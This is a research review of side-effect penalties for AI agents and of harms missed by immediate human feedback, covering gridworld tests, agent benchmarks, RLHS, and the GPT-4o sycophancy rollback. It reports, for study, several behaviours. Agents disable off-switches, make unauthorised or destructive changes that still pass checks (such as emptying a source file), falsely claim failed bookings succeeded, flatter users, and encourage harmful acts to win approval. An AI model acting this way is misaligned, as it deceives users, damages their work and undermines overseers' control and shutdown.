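The simplest measure of deviation asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

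where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. With γ at 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

A penalty of 1 − R(current; baseline) reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. A robot that has broken one vase can then break ninety-nine more without further penalty. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at all states instead of one:

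d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The penalty measures how much harder, on average, the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. Suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms, and there are two vases, each intact or broken, which gives eight states. With γ at 1 and both vases intact, the robot can reach all eight, because it can still break either vase later. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states with that vase intact, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks both, six states are out of reach and the penalty is 0.75.

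Breaking a second vase adds less to the penalty than breaking the first, and each further vase adds less still. In a home with 100 vases, the penalty would be 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.999 for ten, so breaking the other ninety would add almost nothing. The penalty is an average that counts every state equally, whereas people care about some states far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would make the penalty depend on human judgments again.

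### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state of the world when the agent started. This works when the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues used a simulated sushi restaurant to show what happens when something else changes the world too. A conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. The starting state, with the sushi intact, can then no longer be reached, so the penalty rises even though the agent did nothing. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer eats it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

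A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But an agent may earn a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can return the world to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

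The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. Each change counts once, when it happens, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. Used alone, this baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the fall. The remedy is to compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does nothing at that step. In both, the agent does nothing afterward.

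Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in three gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Besides the sushi and the conveyor belt, there was a box that the agent had to move to reach its goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. A score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant unwanted behaviour.

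Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi restaurant with the starting-state baseline, and 0 on the conveyor belt with the inaction baseline and discounting. The simpler penalty for making the baseline unreachable scored 0 on the box with every baseline, because both ways of moving the box make the exact starting state unreachable. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three.

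These scores probably overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty and world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. That measure includes the side effect, which a real designer would not have thought to measure.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures side effects by their effect on goals rather than states. The agent is given a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, which can be random, and is penalised for actions that change how well it could pursue them. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many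 arbitrary goals will therefore often protect the goal its designers forgot to specify.

For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the total discounted reward the agent could still earn for that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Then

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

scale = Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, reaching the window and displaying some flowers. If the robot does nothing, the goals are worth 10 and 8. If it breaks the vase, they are worth 10 and 2, because it would have to display the flowers in a jam jar, which holds them badly. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |2 − 8| = 6. Dividing by the scale, 10 + 8 = 18, gives a scaled penalty of 0.33. If λ is 0.5 and the shortcut through the vase earns a task reward of 1, the shortcut's total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.83. A detour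 that earns 0.9 and leaves both goals untouched has no penalty, so the robot takes the detour.

The result depends on λ. In this example the robot switches at 0.3, and with any smaller weight it breaks the vase.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that it penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalise the agent for becoming more capable to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch would then raise every Qᵢ, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

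The method was tested in five gridworlds, using an agent with 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
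| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version of relative reachability tested here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their baseline and absolute differences, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to count states or goals.

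The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world, which it used to simulate nine steps ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test, because a later shutdown barely affects a comparison made one step ahead. Surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that different goals depend on many of the same things.

AUP should also be easier to scale up, since relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated grids based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells in these grids survive, die or spread by fixed rules, and an agent can easily disturb them. With a single random auxiliary goal, the AUP agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided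 many but not all side effects.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter to the vase's owners because someone may later want the agent to do another task in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. Their method therefore adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each defined as reaching a particular state of the world. A task that would take the agent n steps from its current state contributes γⁿ, and the added reward is proportional to the average over all tasks.

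On its own, this brings the sushi problem back, because some future tasks involve the sushi and give the agent a reason to take it from the customer. Comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start solves this. If the reference agent would need m steps for a task, the task's contribution becomes γ to the power of n or m, whichever is larger.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs five steps. An agent that needs three gets 0.59, the same as an agent that needs five, so it gains nothing by improving on the default. An agent that needs eight gets 0.43. If the reference agent could never complete the task, because the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance events, no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing does. In such worlds, the incentives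 are the same as with relative reachability under the inaction baseline.

The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places it cannot retrieve them from.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
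| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so after collecting one it can never return to the exact starting state. It then loses the reward for reversibility and has no reason to be careful with the boxes.

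The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. A small neural network could handle that world, but the agent still misplaced about a third of the boxes. However, the researchers chose β more realistically than in 2018, taking the largest value that still let the agent do its task (for the neural network, earn at least 90% of the full reward). A designer can find this value without knowing what the side effects are.

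### Preferences inferred from the state of the world

None of these penalties contains information about what people value. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring which features of an environment people care about from its state when the robot starts. People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands intact in a busy corridor, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot can infer that they want it whole. This could supply some of the preferences that comparisons leave out, since the intact vase is evidence even if none of the clips people compared included one.

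The method needs a set of features that describe the world, and Turner and colleagues note that it assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of those features. A robot whose features do not include vases cannot learn to protect them. The method also uses the starting state as its baseline, so Krakovna and colleagues expect it to make the robot interfere when other people or processes change things. The starting state can also be misleading evidence of what people want. An intact vase in a room that nobody enters indicates little about anyone's wishes, and a pile of rubbish may be there only because nobody has had time to move it.

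### Objections to impact penalties

Every baseline described so far relies on inaction or on the starting state, and inaction can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car with coffee in it along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues replied that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action. That makes sense in the sushi example, where the aim is to avoid blaming the agent for what others do, but it still leaves the agent with no penalty for spilling the coffee. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but then someone has to write a separate default for each kind of task.

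The stepwise baseline can also leave the agent with no reason to undo its own harmful effects. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent going to the shops opens the front door, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent gets the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. Unlike in the conveyor belt example, people want the agent to undo its effects here.

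Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to run the baseline from the start of the task. They would prevent unwanted offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to outweigh other damage, that some tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of the finished task, which the agent should leave alone, from the other effects of its actions, which it may reverse. They have no general version of this method for tasks without a clear goal.

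Lindner and colleagues' most serious objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. They describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because it scales the penalty for both kinds of waste equally. AUP could distinguish them if the auxiliary goals included clean water, but the designer would have to think of including it, which again means listing what matters.

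Small actions can also have large but irrelevant consequences. Moving around eventually changes the weather, and an agent that could predict this would be heavily penalised for every action. Lindner and colleagues report a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific futures. The chance of rain next month is about the same whether or not the agent crosses the room. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that used this idea.

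An impact penalty can also block improvements. If the plant's agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage the agent from using it. Penalizing only losses discourages such improvements less, but it also weakens the protection against an agent that disables its off-switch.

The weight λ has a limited range of useful values. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, small values led the agent to push the crate into the corner. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the tasks that end at a goal square, because finishing ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unreachable. A designer might start with a high value and lower it until the agent begins to work, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. They also propose using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. This would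 reserve human judgment for the cases where it is most useful, provided that high penalties are not too frequent.

### Benchmarks of tool-using agents

Language models now do office and programming tasks with tools that change real files and send messages. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents went beyond what they were authorised to do and affected other organisations. Researchers have begun to measure side effects during ordinary tasks, where nobody asks for anything harmful or tries to trick the agent.

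*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a test of whether the agent met the goal and a list of changes the user authorised. A program replays the agent's actions and counts any change not on the list as a side effect, apart from trivial ones such as marking an answered message as read. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested also added an unrequested comment to an internal ticket about the complaint.

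In this approach, the designer lists the permitted changes and treats all others as unauthorised, rather than trying to list every forbidden change. This is feasible when an agent has a few dozen possible actions and each task needs one or two. It would be much harder for a robot, because every movement it makes changes something. According to the paper, even programming tasks would need a new way to define permission.

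Across 2,211 runs, the models met the goal 89.2% of the time and made an unauthorised change 15.2% of the time. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% (252 runs) included an unauthorised change, but 192 of those came from 45 tasks that have no goal test, so every run counts as having met the goal. In these tasks the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the model should ask for clarification. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change.

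SABench measures whether changes were permitted, so some that it counts, such as an unrequested comment on a ticket, may harm nobody. Counting only changes that people outside the workspace could see lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people independently judged 106 of the changes and reached no clear majority on 28. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A developer who compared only their task success would see almost no difference between them.

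Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, study damage caused by programming agents. They started with 200 ordinary tasks, each with a program that checks the solution. A language model then made the instructions slightly vaguer, or gave the agent more discretion, and wrote a second program to detect a particular harm. The researchers kept an altered task if an agent solved it and caused the harm. Otherwise the language model revised the task, up to five versions. From the 1,046 tasks they kept, the researchers selected the 150 that language-model judges rated highest.

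In one of these tasks, the user wants a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content if someone runs it again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The solution passes the check, but the user loses the original file.

Four newer agents that were not used to build the benchmark solved 95.1% of the tasks on average, 58.2% while causing the harm and 37.0% without causing it. The share solved while causing the harm ranged from 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

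Every task in the set had already led some agent to cause harm, so these percentages do not estimate how often programming agents cause damage in normal use. They do show that stronger agents cause harm on many of the same tasks. People who checked 25 of the 150 tasks judged 84% of them valid, so some recorded harms may be false alarms. The benchmark may also have missed some harms, since each task tests for only one.

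Both benchmarks give direct evidence of what a task-success reward leaves out. Developers who train with verifiable rewards score answers with programs like Chen and colleagues' correctness checks. Of the runs that passed those checks, 61.1% also triggered the harm test. A reward based on the checks alone would have given these runs full marks, because it measures the task correctly but does not measure the harm.

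The results do not establish that training on such rewards caused the behaviour, because both benchmarks tested finished models without varying their training. An agent might empty a file because training rewarded quick solutions, because the scripts it learned from did the same, or because the instructions were vague. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found about twice as many unauthorised changes when tasks involved linked records or several tools, but it treats this only as an association.

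The same paper also tested changing only the instructions. On 115 of the tasks, three models were told to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. This cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. The models could be more careful without retraining, although this does not show why they were careless before. To find out whether the reward is responsible, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a penalty for side effects, and compare what they do.

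## Harms that appear after the judgment has been made

The harm from bad medical or financial advice may take months to appear, whereas a user whose agent empties a file can discover the loss the same day. The person who compares two answers for a reward model usually decides within minutes, so the label for such advice can record only the benefit that person expects. A reward model fitted to these labels predicts expected benefit, and training a language model with it then favours answers that raise people's expectations, whether or not the outcome is any better.

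### Delay, hidden information and short-sightedness

A judge can miss a harm because it hasn't happened yet. If an assistant recommends a savings plan that fails ten years later, nobody could have observed the failure on the day of the rating. A judge can also miss a harm because they can't see a fact that already exists. For example, an assistant may report that it has booked a flight when the booking tool returned an error that the judge can't see. Judges can also be short-sighted. Someone who wants a drink tonight may know what drinking does to them and still give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages it.

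Each cause needs a different remedy. Showing the judge the booking tool's output would expose the false report immediately, but no extra information about the present would let the judge know for certain how the savings plan will turn out. Asking for the rating a month later helps with consequences that appear within the month. It may not help with a short-sighted judge, who can still ignore next year's consequences then.

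### A false reassurance about a television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the customer can't:

- Option A costs $1,860 and has 8K.
- Option B costs $1,010, and its resolution is not specified.
- Option C costs $1,438 and has 8K.

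A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and claimed that it had 8K. One trained on ratings given after the purchase recommended C.

Liang and colleagues score the outcome as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B has 8K. Then buying B is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. Buying C is worth 1 if B lacks 8K and 1,010/1,438 = 0.70 if B has it. The average for C is therefore 0.94.

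| Advice | Score the customer expects | Real average score |
|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K" | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| "C has 8K, and B's listing doesn't give a resolution" | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A customer who believes both chatbots and rates them right after the conversations will slightly prefer the false advice. After delivery, four out of five customers who followed that advice will have the wrong television.

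Liang and colleagues call the first column of scores the foresight value and the second the hindsight value. The foresight value depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, so a policy can raise it either by finding a better television or by making a worse one sound better. In this example, the television's resolution was fixed before anyone asked, so a judge with access to the specifications would have caught the false claim. Hidden information therefore contributed to the misleading score as much as delay did.

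### Ratings given in hindsight

The remedy that Liang and colleagues propose is to show the judge what happens next before asking for a rating. Real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical to impose on people, so they simulate them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what, if anything, to buy.
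2. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K.
3. The simulated customer sees the result and picks the store with the better service.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played both the customer and the simulator. The table gives the shopping results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

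| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Buying nothing scores 0, so customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback would have done better to leave the store without asking.

Liang and colleagues then tested two 8-billion-parameter chatbots, one trained on each kind of feedback, on 200 people in the United States. Each person used one chatbot to shop in one of ten scenarios and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

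| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | True score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. But the session took about five minutes, and the purchases were imaginary. The study shows how ratings change when people are told an outcome, and they may change differently when people actually experience it.

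The chatbots learned from simulated customers, so the result also depends on whether those customers choose as people do. In a separate check of ten scenarios, with 30 people per scenario, the simulated customer always chose the same store as the majority. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 attempts.

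### Dependence on the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can help even if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator's prediction of whether the television has 8K doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's beliefs. In one test, they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. With reinforcement learning, this lowered the true score only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

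This argument covers errors the chatbot can cause, but not errors the simulator makes by itself. If a simulator of medical advice omits an interaction between two drugs, every simulated patient who takes both will recover, and the rating won't reflect the interaction. Training could even favour the combination if the simulator overrates it. Simulating whether a television has a listed feature is also much easier than simulating how a patient or an investment will fare.

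The rating also depends on what the simulation shows the judge. Liang and colleagues describe a customer choosing among three dishwashers who wanted the cheapest one with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but the chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no way to learn that the $770 model had them too. In this version of the method, customers learn only about the product they bought, so the chatbot's rating doesn't fall when it leaves out alternatives. A version that reveals all the products would expose the omission, but outside a simulation people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

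The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference between two policies can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If each step is a day, γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 100. With no hindsight, the error can be as large as 99. The maximum error falls to 73 after 30 days of consequences and to 2.5 after a year. These are worst cases, but a month of hindsight guarantees little accuracy when the consequences last for years.

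### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train on ratings from their own users, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of doing this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They simulated users in four kinds of conversation where they expected problems: using a chatbot as a therapist, booking travel, asking whether to try something harmful, and discussing politics.

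The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the simulated conversations. After each round, they trained it further on the answers that got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, which users couldn't check because the error was hidden from them. In therapy conversations, it was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal when they wanted to hear that. This second harm comes from short-sightedness, since users approve of encouragement that will hurt them later.

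In another experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would barely show a harm like this.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

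The simulated users were prompted language models, and Williams and colleagues call their set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't estimate how often this would happen with real users. Training covered only one or two turns of conversation, so the experiments show that a model can learn to exploit short-sighted approval without long-term planning. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable.

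### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Paid evaluators have no personal stake in an answer and limited time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers that models gave before and after preference training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students had ten minutes to check each solution to a programming problem and could run the code.

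Training made people approve of more answers, but it barely improved correctness. On the story questions, training with a general reward model raised approval by 9.4 percentage points. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. A faulty program that passes a ten-minute check does its damage later, when someone uses it.

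A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, considerably weakened this evidence. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, and in about 87% of cases the missing part was needed to find the answer. Neither the reward models nor the model being trained could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

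Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using the full story and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two experiments, but they found that the programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The original study is therefore weak evidence about well-run preference training. It may be better evidence about cases where the judge lacks the facts, as with the customer who can't see the specifications. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

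### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

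OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

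Several checks failed to stop the release. The results of OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if its fault was being too agreeable. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

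After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to giving testers' impressions more weight and to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Weighting long-term satisfaction addresses the delay before harms appear, but people can remain satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them, particularly if they never learn of a better alternative.

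### What real users approve of

Later data from real conversations also suggest that approval is an unreliable sign of benefit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might weaken a person's hold on their own beliefs or decisions. These conversations got a thumbs-up from users more often than conversations in general. But each rating covers a whole conversation, so users may have approved of something else in it, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

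*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions as a reward, partly because they correlate with whether users keep coming back. The reward model predicted this form of approval very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions across ten past updates. But the paper warns that the reward, used alone, would mainly capture a positive tone. Users who return are also not necessarily better off, since people who have become dependent on a chatbot return too.

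*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of successive versions of a chatbot in public use, describes how such ratings can reward the wrong response. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. A model fitted to the ratings therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the final answer useful. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to reward flattery. The developers did not train directly on these signals and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

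### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

Judges who do think ahead can cause a different problem. Suppose someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. They may like vegetables, or they may dislike them and eat them for their health. In the second case, eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, wanted only for what it leads to, and health is the terminal goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a learned reward that confuses the two kinds of goal even slightly can produce very bad behaviour.

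Marklund and colleagues distinguish a state's reward, which measures how good it is to be there now, from its value, which also includes the reward expected to follow. A person comparing two short clips will probably favour the one that ends in a more promising position, but under the standard formula the choice depends only on rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, and the comparisons link all the states, fitting the standard formula produces the value function instead of the reward function.

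The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of succeeding, and success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one at each goal. Suppose the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 2 instead of −1.

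| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round the cycle | (−1 + 100)/102 = 0.97 | (2 + 100)/102 = 1.00 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 2 |

The learned reward still scores the terminal goal 50 times as high as the instrumental one. But the agent can collect 2 points at every step by staying at the instrumental goal, and it can collect the terminal goal's 100 points only about once in 102 steps. Training therefore favours the policy with the worst possible true reward. A mixture of 97% reward and 3% value is enough to produce roughly these scores, because the instrumental goal's value is almost as high as the terminal goal's.

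According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger arises when the agent can't reach the rewarding state often but can easily remain in a promising one that is bad in itself. They cite 2018 experiments that trained Atari agents on human preferences, in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They also imagine a chatbot that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward function learned from therapy transcripts might give the chatbot points for each short success. The chatbot would stop earning these points once the patient was cured, so it might never move on to longer periods.

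The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorems about bad behaviour cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real learned rewards. The problem matters more for agents that collect a score at every step than for chatbots trained on one answer at a time. Such a chatbot's score should include future benefit, because the policy has no later step at which to collect it again. For agents, hindsight ratings could make the problem worse if developers attach them to individual steps.

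Developers could fit a formula with separate terms for reward and expected future reward. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would separate the two perfectly, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause the failure.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Developers could follow up with users after weeks or months instead of relying on simulators or predictions, but by then the model has usually changed. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, an outcome measured six months after a conversation reflects a model at least two updates old. A reward model trained on such outcomes would have to score answers from a newer policy, which is a response shift.

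It is also hard to tell which answer caused an outcome. A person who loses money may have had dozens of conversations with a chatbot, read the news and listened to friends. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the model solves part of this problem, because other influences then balance out on average. Large companies have enough users to run such a trial. If one version raises the share of users with a bad outcome from 10% to 11%, a trial with about 15,000 users per version has an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

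A trial that compares versions of a model indicates which version did more harm, but not which of its answers were responsible. That is enough for a developer to block a release or restore an old version. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, so the developer would still have to use a judge or a simulator to decide which answers to discourage. The trial also has to last long enough for the harm to appear, and it has to measure the right outcome. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update tested versions on real users, but it relied on their ratings, preferences and usage, and users liked the faulty behavior.

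## Rare harms and the limits of average accuracy

A trial with 15,000 users per version can detect a rise in a harm from 10% to 11% of users. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, each group will contain only one or two cases, which is too few to tell whether a new version made it more common. Such harms still matter because popular systems handle so many requests. At a billion requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests happens 1,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody observed during development can become prominent once the public uses a model.

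### Ten cases in 50,000 comparisons

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. A dataset of 50,000 compared pairs contains 100,000 answers, so about 10 of them contain this harm. A reward model that ranks all ten of those pairs incorrectly loses 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. A model that does not detect the harm loses even less, because it will rank some of the ten correctly for other reasons.

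Nobody would notice such a small loss of accuracy. On 5,000 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, about thirty times the loss. The held-out set would contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time.

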